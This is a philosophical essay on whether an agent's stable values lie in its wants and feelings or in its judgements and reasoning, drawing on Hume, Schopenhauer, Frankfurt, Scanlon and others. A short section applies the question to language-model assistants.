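# Where an agent's stable values lie: in its goals and feelings, or in its beliefs and reasoning

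## The question and the concepts it needs

People learn, argue and change their minds, yet something about them often seems to stay the same. People usually call this character, or values. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of. Some place it in what a person wants and feels, others in what a person believes and how that person reasons. Researchers now ask the same question about artificial intelligence.

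A night nurse on a ward for elderly patients has for years given restless patients a mild sedative, which the doctors leave to the night staff's discretion. Then the nurse reads a clinical trial in which patients on the sedative slept no longer than patients on a placebo, and fell more often. The nurse stops giving the drug that week. A colleague on the same ward stops in the same week, but does so because the colleague no longer cares about the patients and finds fetching the drug a nuisance.

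The drug log alone shows the same change for both people. Most people would still say that the colleague's values changed and the nurse's did not. They could point out that the nurse will go back to the sedative if a larger trial next year overturns the result, while no trial will make the colleague go back to the cupboard. On this reading, the nurse has cared about the patients' good throughout and now has new information about how to serve it.

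This natural reading already takes a side, because concern for patients is only one thing that stayed the same. The nurse also kept a respect for good evidence, a view about what justifies medicating someone who can't sleep, and a sense of what being a nurse involves. If the nurse had felt as tenderly as ever towards the patients but ignored the trial, would we say that the nurse's values were intact?

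### Beliefs, desires and goals

A belief is a state that aims to represent how things are and that should give way to contrary evidence. The nurse, for example, once believed that the sedative helped patients sleep. Most philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a stance or opinion about a proposition, the thing that a sentence expresses. Desires, hopes and imaginings are also propositional attitudes, but belief has a special tie to truth. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, it is a mistake to believe that snow is black but not to imagine it. The definition includes "should" because actual beliefs respond to evidence only "more-or-less", as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts it.

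A desire is a state that disposes the agent to make things a certain way. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is as the believer takes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the agent wants it. If a nurse finds the patients awake, a belief that they are asleep needs revising, whereas a desire for them to be asleep disposes the nurse to help them fall asleep.

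Philosophers disagree about what a desire is beyond this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make some, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps thinking about it and finds that tea seems a good idea. On the most widely held theory, only the tendency to act is essential, and to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The philosopher Dennis Stampe objected with the example of a tennis player who believes that a certain serve will produce a double fault, and whose belief, through nerves, causes exactly that serve. The player is disposed to double fault but does not want to. Some rival theories treat pleasure as essential, while others hold that wanting something is believing it good. The latter view would remove much of the distinction between desires and beliefs.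 David Lewis argued that it leads to inconsistency within standard decision theory, because a rational agent revises beliefs and desires by different rules. Defenders have since tried to reformulate the view to avoid this result.

To find what is stable in an agent, we need to distinguish a desire from its momentary effects. Ben may want new skates for three months but think of them only now and then. Philosophers call this a standing desire, and it becomes occurrent when it is active in his mind. How strongly a desire motivates someone can also vary. A person who wants a child to flourish will do less about it when sleepy or low than when cheerful and wide awake, but the child's welfare does not seem to matter less to that person when they are tired or low.

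Some desires also depend on others. A final goal is something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something wanted as a means to something else. The nurse wanted to give the sedative to help the patients, and so stopped wanting to give it after coming to believe that it did harm. A change in an instrumental goal is therefore weak evidence of a change in the agent's final goals. The same goal can be of both kinds, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

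### Feelings, traits and values

An affective disposition is a standing tendency to respond to a kind of situation with a certain emotion or attraction. For example, a cat that dislikes a child need not be angry now, but it tends to become angry when the child comes near (Chest of Books, *Emotions Emotional Dispositions*). Affective dispositions differ from passing moods and, on one view, from temperament. Deonna and Teroni (2009), in *Taking affective explanations to heart*, hold that explaining behaviour by someone's character or sentiments appeals to how that person evaluates things, while explaining it by temperament does not. A gloomy nurse and a cheerful one, for instance, may differ in temperament but care about exactly the same things.

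A character trait is a lasting tendency to act, feel and notice in a certain way. An honest person, to take the usual example, tells few lies, but is also bothered by misleading headlines and notices when a true remark would deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* describes a virtue, an excellent trait, as something that "goes all the way down", unlike the habit of drinking tea. Because traits include wants, feelings and ways of seeing a situation, it is true enough that an agent's stable values lie in its character, but this doesn't settle whether they lie in its goals and feelings or in its beliefs and reasoning.

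"Value" is the hardest of these words to define without assuming an answer to the question. Roughly, to value something is to treat it as important in its own right. The usual signs are acting for its sake, responding emotionally to how it fares, and giving it weight in deliberation. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) surveys more detailed philosophical accounts, which disagree about what valuing is. Gary Watson ties valuing something closely to judging it good, while Lewis defines it as desiring to desire it. Michael Smith takes it to be a belief that the thing is valuable. Samuel Scheffler adds to such a belief a vulnerability to emotions about the thing and a readiness to treat it as a source of reasons.

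A person can also show some signs of valuing something while lacking others. Jahn and Beck imagine Barak, a devoted partner to Abby until he sinks into depression. He then makes no effort to resolve their quarrels, hardly reacts to her good or bad news and forgets her needs, yet he sincerely says that he still values the partnership. If valuing consists in the dispositions themselves, which Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, Barak no longer values the partnership. If it consists in an underlying mental state that represents the partnership as valuable, which they call the layer-account, he may well value it as before, even though the usual effects are missing. Jahn and Beck don't choose between the accounts, but they suggest that the choice will depend largely on whether we want the concept for explaining behaviour more deeply or for predicting how people will act when it matters.

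If the colleague on the night ward who stopped giving the sedative is depressed, and would look after the patients again once well, it is no longer obvious that the colleague's values changed.

### Three tests, and an addict

Ordinary intuition is a poor guide to which part of a person is the real one. In *The True Self*, Strohminger, Knobe and Newman review experiments showing that people's own morals strongly influence this judgement. For example, liberals tend to count a person's homosexual urges as part of the true self, and conservatives tend not to. People are slightly more likely to assign feelings to the true self than cooler states of mind, but whether they choose a feeling or a belief depends on which they think is good. Asking people what someone is like "deep down" will therefore probably reveal what they approve of in that person.

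Explicit tests do better. Call the part of an agent that best meets the following three its core.

- Persistence: it stays the same while the rest of the agent changes.
- Explanation: it accounts for what the agent does across many situations and many states of knowledge.
- Endorsement: it is what the agent sides with when reflecting on a conflict within.

Persistence, influence on behavior, or endorsement alone is not enough to make something a stable value. A lifelong stutter persists, but it isn't one of the speaker's values. Hunger explains much of what people do, but it isn't a value either. A person can sincerely endorse a New Year's resolution and drop it by February.

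The tests can also disagree about the same person. The standard example comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will, which describes an addict who hates the addiction, fights it by every available means and always loses. Lecture notes from Pomona College define Frankfurt's terms for the case. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take the drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition also requires wanting that first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. A doctor who wanted to feel an addict's craving to understand patients better, but had no wish to take the drug, would have a second-order desire without the volition. The unwilling addict has a second-order volition in favour of the desire to abstain.

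Suppose that the craving has lasted fifteen years, through three jobs and a marriage. It does well on persistence, and also on explanation, since it accounts for where the addict's money goes, whom the addict sees and most of the lies. It fails on endorsement, because the addict regards it as an alien force and sides with the wish to be rid of it. That wish may be just as persistent, and only it explains the repeated attempts at treatment. Much of the disagreement between the rival theories is about how to weigh these results against one another.

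Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with the craving and would take steps to revive it if it faded, so this addict endorses the craving as well as having it. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire wins, so there is no endorsement to test for. Frankfurt places all non-human animals and young children in this class.

Real addicts don't fit neatly into any of these types. Doug McConnell's *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* cites interviews in which one user said, "I love using; I just don't like the shit that comes with it," and another called two years on heroin among the best of their life. McConnell suggests that some people struggling to recover may care about being high at certain times and completely repudiate it at others, and that the cares that remain steadier over time have a better claim to belong to the deep self. If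 that is right, what a person endorses can also fail to persist. If an addict sincerely sides with abstinence on Monday and with the drug on Friday, asking a third time will not settle which answer to believe.

### Four answers

One view is that the core is what the agent wants and feels, so a nurse's concern for patients stays constant and beliefs only direct it. Another view is that the core is what the agent judges worth doing and why, so the nurse's standards for a good reason matter more than any feeling. A third view places the core in the agent's conception of itself, or what the philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description (such as "nurse") under which people value themselves and find their actions worth doing. Sceptics say there is no single core, only a mix of habits, wants and opinions that different situations bring out.

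### Language models

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that produces text. In pre-training, developers adjust those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in a vast collection of books, web pages and code. For example, to predict well how a story continues after David gives Linda a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself, a model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the word "persona" for a character that a model can enact in this way.

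In post-training, developers further adjust the model using dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. The Assistant is the persona that chatbot users interact with. Marks and colleagues, who write for the AI company Anthropic, hold that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the system behaves. They leave open whether the underlying model has any goals beyond the Assistant's.

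Many models write out working text, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer, which it may not do. Researchers can also find patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in human writing. Adding one of these patterns to the model's activity while it runs, a technique called steering, makes the Assistant show the corresponding trait.

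Even so, people judge these systems largely by what they write and do, and the systems' knowledge keeps changing. Users give them documents, the systems search the web, and developers train successors on newer text. An assistant that recommended a sedative last year and warns against it now may be in the nurse's position, with the same aims and better information, or its aims may have changed. Whether anyone could ever tell a changed want from a changed belief by behaviour alone is a separate, hard problem. If an assistant's values lie in wants that stay the same while its information changes, a developer who has examined them once knows something about how it will act on facts it hasn't been tested on. But if they lie in its judgements, a persuasive document might change the values themselves, and the developer can rely much less on last year's examination.

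## The view that the core is what an agent wants and feels

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the classic case for this view in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reasoning can show people how to get what they want but cannot by itself make them want anything. If he is right, the night nurse got only information from the sedative trial, and acted on it out of a concern for patients that no trial could have supplied.

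### Hume's argument

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds, one about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and the other about causes and effects. Nobody acts on arithmetic alone. A merchant totals an account to learn what sum will settle the debt, so the arithmetic matters only because of the effect of paying that sum.

Reasoning about causes has a closer connection to action. When people expect pleasure or pain from something, they feel drawn to it or averse to it, and they come to feel the same way about whatever they think will cause or prevent that pleasure or pain. Someone who dreads toothache, for example, comes to want a dentist's appointment. Reasoning directs the feeling by finding these causal connections. But a person who cared about neither a cause nor its effect could learn that one produces the other and remain unmoved. Hume concludes that the impulse to act never comes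 from reasoning.

Hume also thinks that reasoning cannot hold back a passion, his word for any desire or emotion. He argues that only an opposing impulse can check an impulse, and that if reasoning could supply one, it could also start an action by itself, which he denies. This argument is behind his remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that a passion cannot conflict with the facts. A belief can be false because it is a sort of copy of how things are, but a passion, he says, copies nothing. An angry person's anger no more refers to some further object than the person's height does. People can call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief, either that something exists or that some means will work, and even then the fault lies in the belief. He concludes, notoriously, that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed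 than have a scratched finger is not reasoning badly.

Hume's comparison with height is the weakest part of this, because people are angry at someone about something, and it is hard to describe their anger without mentioning either. His argument about causes is better, but it assumes that reasoning deals only with relations of ideas and with cause and effect. He states this assumption here more than he defends it, and it will be rejected by anyone who believes that reasoning can also show us that a thing is worth pursuing, and that this discovery can move us.

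Hume explains the everyday experience of reason fighting passion, as when someone gets up at five to study, by arguing that some passions are calm. His examples include benevolence, love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for what is good. These passions cause so little disturbance that people know them mainly by their effects and mistake them for reason. He defines strength of mind as the calm passions prevailing over the violent ones, though nobody manages this every time. A core made of wants would therefore consist largely of things the person seldom feels. A parent may notice anger at a child several times a week but hardly ever notice the concern that explains most of what the parent does each day.

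### Are wants basic, or only present?

Michael Smith published the best-known modern argument for Hume's view in 1987 and developed it in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). Smith argues that acting for a reason involves having a goal, and that to have a goal is to be in a state that the world must change to fit. States with that direction of fit are desires, so anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

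Smith explains direction of fit by how beliefs and desires respond to evidence. Evidence that something is not the case tends to end the belief that it is, whereas a desire for it tends to survive and prompt action. This corrects Hume's comparison of passions with height, because a desire can be about something without being true or false.

But the argument covers only the moment of action. Suppose reasoning alone convinces the nurse that patients' dignity matters more than a quiet ward, and the nurse starts to want to protect that dignity. The nurse's next action will then involve both a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, as Smith requires, but a judgement produced the desire. Direction of fit shows that people always have a desire when they act for reasons, but it does not settle whether desires are basic.

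Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, explains actions by pairing intrinsic desires, which are desires for final goals, with beliefs about means. But he thinks reasoning can change intrinsic desires, because when people who are trying to be coherent change their beliefs about what is desirable in itself, their intrinsic desires change to match. Neil Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, objects that if reasoning can do this without help from earlier desires, it seems to rule desire rather than serve it. His principle, "Desire Out? Desire In!", holds that reasoning can change what someone desires only if it starts from a desire. On this principle, a woman who wants to see her sister can come to want a ticket when she learns that a train goes there, but she could not come to want her sister's company merely by concluding that family ties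 are valuable.

That principle would make wants basic as far as reasoning is concerned, but it needs evidence about how people think, which an analysis of the word "desire" can't provide. Sinhababu accepts this and defends his theory only as a truth about human psychology, allowing that other kinds of agent might work differently. So even if he is right about people, an artificial agent's values might not lie in its wants.

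In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Philip Pettit made a related complaint, that Smith's original paper missed the central issue between the two camps and did not settle it in Hume's favour. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe another danger. If anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, the theory becomes trivial, because every action then has a desire behind it by definition.

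To avoid this, Sinhababu gives desire several marks besides its tendency to produce action. People enjoy thinking about what they want, as Nora does with her tea, and it draws their attention. They are pleased when it becomes more likely and displeased when it becomes less likely, and vivid images of it strengthen the desire. Desires also come in two kinds. Someone who wants a delicious meal feels delight or disappointment, while someone who is averse to missing a flight feels relief or anxiety. We can therefore test the claim that a desire lies behind an action. If a man says that he keeps a promise purely from duty, but is anxious when a delay threatens it and relieved when he has kept it, he shows the marks of an aversion to breaking it.

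### Desires that judgement seems to produce

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that some desires result from reasons. Hunger just comes over people, but someone who finds the refrigerator empty and decides to go shopping has what Nagel calls a motivated desire, one reached by deliberation. A follower of Hume can easily accept this case, since the wish to shop comes from hunger. Prudence is harder for a Humean to explain. For example, a woman of thirty realises that she will need money at seventy and starts paying into a pension. She now wants to provide for her old age, but on Nagel's view we may be entitled to say so only because the realisation moved her. In that case, the desire does not explain why she was moved.

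Smith replied that whatever motivates a desire must include a goal, and that to have a goal is to desire something. In the pension case, the desire might be a standing one for her own welfare at any age. This reply is not enough to answer Nagel, because he claims that recognising a reason can give someone a goal she did not have before.

Sinhababu's marks of desire offer a better way to argue about such cases. Stephen Darwall describes Roberta, who grew up sheltered, sees a film about the hardships of textile workers, and joins a boycott to support them. Darwall thinks she need not have had an earlier desire that explains her decision. Sinhababu answers that she already wanted people not to suffer, though little in her life had brought the desire out. That would explain why the film distressed her, and why it moved her to act when a table of wages might not have.

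He takes the point about vividness from Hume, who illustrated it with a story from ancient Athens. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks. The Athenians let only Aristides hear it, and when he reported that it was very advantageous but unjust, they unanimously rejected it. A historian took this as proof of their passion for justice. Hume thought it more likely that "advantage" was too general an idea to excite anyone. If they could have pictured the burning fleet and the raids to follow, they might have accepted the plan.

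Still, a standing desire attributed to Roberta after the event is a convincing explanation only if she showed signs of it earlier, for example if stories of hardship had always upset her. Without such signs, a hidden desire to prevent suffering is very hard to distinguish from an ability to be moved by the fact that people are suffering.

In 1994 Smith hoped to show that ideal reasoners would all end up with the same intrinsic desires, but he now thinks the attempt failed, which helps the Humean side. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises as carefully as they can. One ends up with utilitarian beliefs and desires, and the other with contractualist ones, which concern what people can justify to each other. Nobody can say which of them reasoned badly without first assuming an answer to the question they disagree about. Smith now tries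 to derive shared moral requirements from the nature of agency instead. The example suggests that careful argument can make a person's ends more orderly without supplying them. But the two philosophers also started from different beliefs about what is valuable, so it doesn't show that the difference lay in their wants.

### Schopenhauer: the will stays, knowledge changes

A Humean, who places lasting values in wants, can explain why people convert, lose their ambitions and fall out of love, but cannot guarantee that any want will last. Some of these changes are shallow. Hume says he may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and stop once someone convinces him he is wrong. He still likes good tastes. Other changes go deeper. Grief, age, habit or a new friendship may alter what someone wants for its own sake. The theory rules out only a change by reasoning that starts from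 no desire at all.

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer argues in *The World as Will and Presentation* (1818, more often translated as *The World as Will and Representation*) that a person's character never changes. He uses "will" to name the striving that makes people what they are, and he holds that it comes before knowledge, which is only its tool. On his view, people call something good because they already will it, rather than willing it because they have recognised it as good. In section 55 he repeats Seneca's phrase *velle non discitur* ("willing is not learned").

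Schopenhauer accepts that a person's conduct can change while their will stays the same, because motives can affect people only through what they know or believe. Suppose a man is convinced that a future life will repay each of his good deeds a hundredfold. He gives alms generously, but as an investment. If he lost his faith, the same egoism would lead him to take instead of give. His neighbours would think he had turned greedy, but on Schopenhauer's account his character would not have changed.

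Schopenhauer explains repentance in the same way. He holds that people cannot repent of what they willed, only of what they did when a mistake led them to act against their will. Someone may act more selfishly than suits his character because he exaggerated his own hardships, or less selfishly because he trusted others too much. In either case, he will be sorry when his belief about what he did changes.

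Schopenhauer's reason for thinking that character cannot change is metaphysical. He holds that a person's underlying nature, which he calls the intelligible character, is an act of will outside time, and that only things in time can change. The empirical character is that nature as it appears in conduct. He agrees with Kant that someone who knew a person's empirical character and motives completely could calculate the person's future actions as one calculates an eclipse.

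A reader who does not accept a will outside time can still usefully look for a changed belief before inferring a changed character, as the almsgiver shows. But if a hidden change of belief can explain any change of conduct, no observation could count against a fixed character. The almsgiver's case avoids this problem because we know which belief his giving is supposed to depend on. If he lost his faith and went on giving, egoism would no longer explain the alms.

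Kienhow Goh, in *Schopenhauer on the Role of the Intellect in Human Action*, examines how much of the claim can be defended. A man with an altruistic nature may do nothing about suffering because he believes it is divine justice, and start to help when he gives up that belief. He acts in character both times. But people also act out of character, for instance when a sudden emotion keeps every opposing motive out of mind. Goh therefore thinks Schopenhauer overstates his case in saying that a character and a type of motive together fix a type of action. He finds it defensible to say that people tend not to act against their true selves for long. This claim is much more modest, and evidence from a person's life could count against it, which is not true of the claim that the will is outside time.

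### Acquired character

Schopenhauer holds that character never changes, and that people praised for developing character have instead developed knowledge of the character they already had. In his view, people learn what they want only by watching what they do, and until then they pursue one thing after another, like children at a fair who grab at everything. He uses the term "acquired character" for an accurate knowledge of one's own will, strengths and weaknesses, which lets a person act on that will steadily and ignore passing moods.

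Sean Murphy, in *Acquired character*, illustrates this with someone who becomes a vet out of love for animals but finds that compassion gets in the way during surgery. This person might do better as a volunteer at an animal shelter. The compassion was real, but the person misjudged where it could do some good. Murphy says that people who know themselves this well can turn that knowledge into rules, such as keeping quiet around someone they dislike. He also reports John Atwell's worry that Schopenhauer's theory seems to allow someone to be "really" compassionate without ever acting compassionately, which Atwell finds absurd.

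Scholars disagree about whether Schopenhauer held one theory of character throughout. In *Experiencing Character as a Key for a Present-Day Interpretation of Schopenhauer*, Matthias Koßler (2022) argues that Schopenhauer's prize essays of around 1840 contradict his main work. He reads the essays as treating intelligible character as an innate and unchangeable metaphysical entity. On his reading of the main work, intelligible character must be understood in relation to experience, and reason lets people partly resist a motive. Human nature is then a field of possibilities from which people make themselves individuals by using their rationality.

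If Koßler is right, Schopenhauer's main work gives reasoning a share in forming character, and so supports the view that wants come first less reliably. Section 55 gives Koßler some support, since Schopenhauer insists there that people learn their characters from experience and can weigh abstract motives against present impressions. But in the same section he calls the intelligible character unalterable and says that a person is what he is once and for all. He later revised the section to mention his prize-winning essay, so he evidently saw no contradiction between the two works. Murphy draws on both for a single account of acquired character. The charge of inconsistency therefore looks overstated, at least about whether character can change.

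### Frankfurt: caring about something

Most of what people want has little to do with who they are. Schopenhauer proposed to look at considered acts instead of wishes, because a wish shows only what a human being might want, while a considered act shows what a particular person does want. Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a difficult case for this proposal, because he may carefully plan his next drug purchase while hating his addiction.

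In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), Frankfurt began to set out his later answer, that the desires that define a person are those involved in caring. Someone can want an ice cream badly and not mind if the desire fades, but a man who cares about a dying language also wants to go on wanting its survival, and would try to revive his interest if it weakened. He has tied himself to the language, so he gains when it does well and loses when it does badly. Caring is also directed at the future, and nobody can care about something for just an instant. Caring in Frankfurt's sense therefore includes both persistence and endorsement. He thinks of it as a way in which a person's will is organised, rather than as a belief that the thing is valuable or as a feeling, although it usually brings feelings with it.

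Frankfurt uses the term volitional necessity for cases where a person cares about something so deeply that they cannot act against it. He describes a mother who decides after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, then finds that she can't do it. She still believes adoption would be best, but she does not want to be able to go through with it. An unwilling addict also cannot resist a craving, but regards the craving as alien, whereas the mother's inability comes from what she cares about. Frankfurt holds that such limits define what a person essentially is. A person cannot directly control them, but they can change over the years.

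The mother is an important case because her judgement conflicts with her caring, and most people would look for her deepest values in the caring. But perhaps she judged all along that a mother does not give up her child, and merely failed to take this into account when she deliberated. Frankfurt would resist that reading, since he holds that love need not be a response to worth. In his view, parents find their children precious because they love them, not because they have compared them with other people's children and found them superior. Like Schopenhauer, he thinks the judgement of value follows from the attachment.

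### Byrnes: valence

In *Valence & Normativity*, the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes describes a mechanism that could produce such attachments. In his model, one part of the brain generates thoughts and another assigns each thought a valence, a single number that can be positive or negative. If the thought "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces it, probably one that involves staying in bed.

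Byrnes suggests that the valence of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the valences of its parts, with the weights depending on what the person is attending to. For instance, someone might like the idea of going to the gym because it keeps a New Year's resolution, but dislike the idea of spending an hour in a cold, noisy room. They might go on Monday and stay home on Tuesday because their attention shifted, even though neither attitude changed.

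Valence comes from innate drives, which Byrnes describes as circuits specified by the genes, mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Some make pain bad and eating when hungry good, and he thinks others underlie compassion, revenge and the wish for approval. A learning process then spreads valence from one thought to another. If opening Twitter has often led straight to a "like", the thought of opening Twitter becomes attractive too. Someone's values, in the ordinary sense, would then be largely learned attractions and aversions to thoughts. Byrnes prefers to call these "desires" and keeps "values" for what people profess when asked.

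On this model, judgements can produce new, "motivated" desires by passing on an attraction that was already there. Byrnes imagines telling someone that it is important to wear trousers with an even number of belt loops, because otherwise the number would be odd. The listener has no reason to care. If he says instead that some principle would bring justice to the oppressed, the listener is interested, because that idea already has positive valence. This account is close to Sinhababu's principle, but adds a learning process that carries it out.

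Byrnes treats endorsing a desire as another case of wanting. A smoker who wants to quit finds the thought of a cigarette attractive and the thought of having that urge unattractive. Which one prevails depends on whether the smoker is attending to the taste or to the kind of person they would like to be. The thought about the urge has no special authority over the urge itself. Caring and merely wanting, which Frankfurt distinguishes, would then both be desires that differ only in what they are about.

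This is still a proposal, and Byrnes supports it mostly with everyday examples and ideas from reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. A more direct test is to study patients who lose much of their emotional response after a brain injury but still reason well.

The model also supports stable values less than it first appears to. Innate drives persist, but Byrnes says explicitly that they are not goals. Goals such as getting out of debt are built from concepts that people learn during their lives, and those concepts can change. The way people reflect can change too. Someone who comes to like trusting their gut will then deliberate differently, and Byrnes sees no obvious reason why such a process should lead to one fixed result.

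Because valence attaches to concepts, what a person wants also depends on how they divide up the world. Byrnes and a friend, for example, tend to agree on specific questions of economic policy. The word "capitalism" has strongly negative associations for the friend and positive ones for Byrnes, but they also disagree about what counts as capitalism, and the two disagreements mostly cancel out. Someone who knew only how each of them felt about the word would wrongly expect them to support opposite policies.

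## The view that the core is what an agent judges and why

If what people want depends on how they understand the world, their understanding may be more basic than their wants. On this view, the night nurse cares about the patients because the nurse believes their good matters, and gave up the sedative because the trial was a reason to. The nurse also has feelings, but they depend on these judgements and would change with them. The stable core is a set of standards for what counts as a good reason.

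### Socrates: wrongdoing as a mistake

The classic argument is in Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates denies that anyone does wrong knowingly. Most people think someone can know what is best but still do something else because they are overcome by pleasure.

Socrates starts from a belief that he thinks these people share, that things are good only so far as they bring pleasure and bad only so far as they bring pain. Suppose a man eats a rich dinner knowing that it will make him ill. People explain that pleasure overcame him. But if pleasure is the only good, they are claiming that he did something bad because a good smaller than the harm overcame him. Socrates finds this ridiculous. He thinks the man must have misjudged the amounts of pleasure and pain. Nearby pleasures look bigger than they are, as nearby objects do, so people need a skill of measuring that corrects for distance.

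The argument needs the premise that pleasure is the only good, which few readers accept. Without it, the man may have wanted the pleasure more than he thought it was worth. The comparison with distance is more convincing, since people do overrate what is near and regret it later. If all wrongdoing came from this mistake, good character would consist of knowledge, and people could become good by learning what is good. Schopenhauer believed the opposite, that nobody learns to will.

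### Reasons and ways of seeing

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends a version that does not rely on the premise about pleasure. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he calls an attitude judgement-sensitive if an ideally rational person would form it when they judged that there was enough reason for it, and lose it when they judged that there was not. Resentment is judgement-sensitive. If a woman resents a colleague for leaving her off a guest list, then learns that her invitation went to an old address, her resentment should fade. If it lingers, she will probably think she is being unreasonable. Hunger is not judgement-sensitive, because nobody expects an argument to end it.

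Scanlon thinks that most desires are like the resentment. To want something is usually to see something in its favour, and an urge without any such judgement looks very unlike a value. Warren Quinn imagined a man who feels driven to turn on every radio he comes across, though he sees nothing good in doing so and doesn't want to hear anything. It is hard to say that this man values switched-on radios. Scanlon does allow that people's attention doesn't always follow their judgement. Someone may keep looking at advertisements for a new computer after deciding that the old one will do.

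Gregory, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, goes further and holds that wanting to do something just is believing that one has a reason to do it. He points out that people asked whether they want a spare plane ticket to China think about the sights, the food and the weather rather than their own feelings. He also separates the feeling of hunger from the desire to eat, since a person on a religious fast may feel hungry without wanting to eat.

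Michael Smith's argument seems to rule out a state that is both a belief and a desire, because beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit. Gregory replies that one state can have both directions if it has them for different propositions. My belief that I have a reason to go to China should fit the facts about my reasons, and it also disposes me to make it true that I go, so there is no inconsistency. But a Humean can still ask why the food counts in favour of the trip for one person and not for another, and the obvious answer is that one of them likes eating. The ticket case shows that desires respond to considerations, but not what gives those considerations their weight.

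In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argues that a kind person's way of seeing a situation can explain what they do. Suppose two people on their way to a party meet a friend in distress, and only one of them stays. On McDowell's view, the kind person sees the distress as a reason to stay, and this is enough to explain why they stay. A Humean would say instead that both people saw the same facts and one had an extra desire to help. McDowell allows that the kind person wanted to help, but he thinks we attribute that desire to them because of how they saw the situation. For a fully virtuous person, the party is not a competing reason to leave. Someone who stays but keeps thinking about the party has self-control, which McDowell ranks below virtue.

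A Humean can reply that caring directs attention, as hunger does. Hungry people notice food that others walk past, and people who care about others may notice distress in the same way. McDowell also has to say that someone who describes the friend's distress accurately but feels no pull to help has failed to see something, and it is difficult to say what without mentioning the pull. Still, he is right that kindness involves more than a strong wish to help, since a person with the wish but no sense of when help is welcome would do a lot of harm.

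### Weakness of will

The main objection to all these accounts is that people often judge one thing best and do another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes this as acting freely and intentionally against one's better judgement, meaning one's judgement about which option is better overall. In an example from Encyclopedia.com's *Weakness of the Will*, a student believes it would be best to stay in and study tonight but freely goes to a party. The student's judgement doesn't explain this choice, as it should if it were the core.

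Socrates would say that no one freely acts against a judgement they still hold, and some modern philosophers, including R. M. Hare and Gary Watson, have agreed. On this view, the student may have changed their mind at the last minute or been unable to resist. That is often true, but some students go to the party while still saying they shouldn't. And if a student's judgement reverses every time there is a party, it isn't very persistent, so Socrates would be keeping the link between judgement and action at the expense of much of the judgement's stability.

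Donald Davidson proposed that the student judges staying in to be better in the light of all the reasons, but also judges outright that going is better, and acts on the outright judgement. The student is irrational because the outright judgement should have followed the considered one. This account keeps every free action tied to some judgement, but the outright judgement looks like an invention to fill a gap. As Tenenbaum reports, many philosophers doubt that weak-willed people make this outright judgement, and David Pears and Michael Bratman have argued that people can act against their outright judgements too.

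Richard Holton and Alison McIntyre instead take weakness of will to be a failure to carry out an intention formed earlier. Suppose a man resolves in the morning not to drink, and in the evening decides too readily that one glass would be fine. On this view he is weak-willed, even though he acts on his judgement at the time. Holton offered this partly as an account of what people ordinarily mean by "weakness of will", but Stroud and Svirsky (2025), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, record that others questioned it and that Holton himself became less sure. The case of the student with the coat still needs explaining, whatever the phrase means.

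Gregory replies by separating desire from motivation. Sally knows that she has very good reasons to stop smoking, but she continues. If asked, she would say that she would prefer to stop. Gregory concludes that she wants to quit, as his theory requires, but that this desire does not motivate her to do so. Desires have the power to motivate just as beer has the power to make people drunk, but neither always does so.

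This seems true to how smokers talk. But it means that something other than Sally's beliefs about reasons must explain why she lights the next cigarette, and a Humean will want to call it a desire. Like the unwilling addict's wish to be free of the drug, her judgement still explains her attempts to stop, and she sides with it against the craving. Weakness of will therefore shows that judgement is not the only cause of what people do, but judgement could still be the core.

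A more serious counterexample is Frankfurt's case of a mother who judges that giving her child up for adoption would be best, but finds she cannot do it. She endorses her inability, so her considered judgement determines neither what she does nor what she endorses.

### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

David Lewis objected to the view on different grounds. In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), he describes a philosophy department that must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and fair-minded, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have overridden your desire. Lewis replies that your vote also came from a desire, the cold desire to hire the best person, as opposed to a warm desire like the wish to have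 Neiss around.

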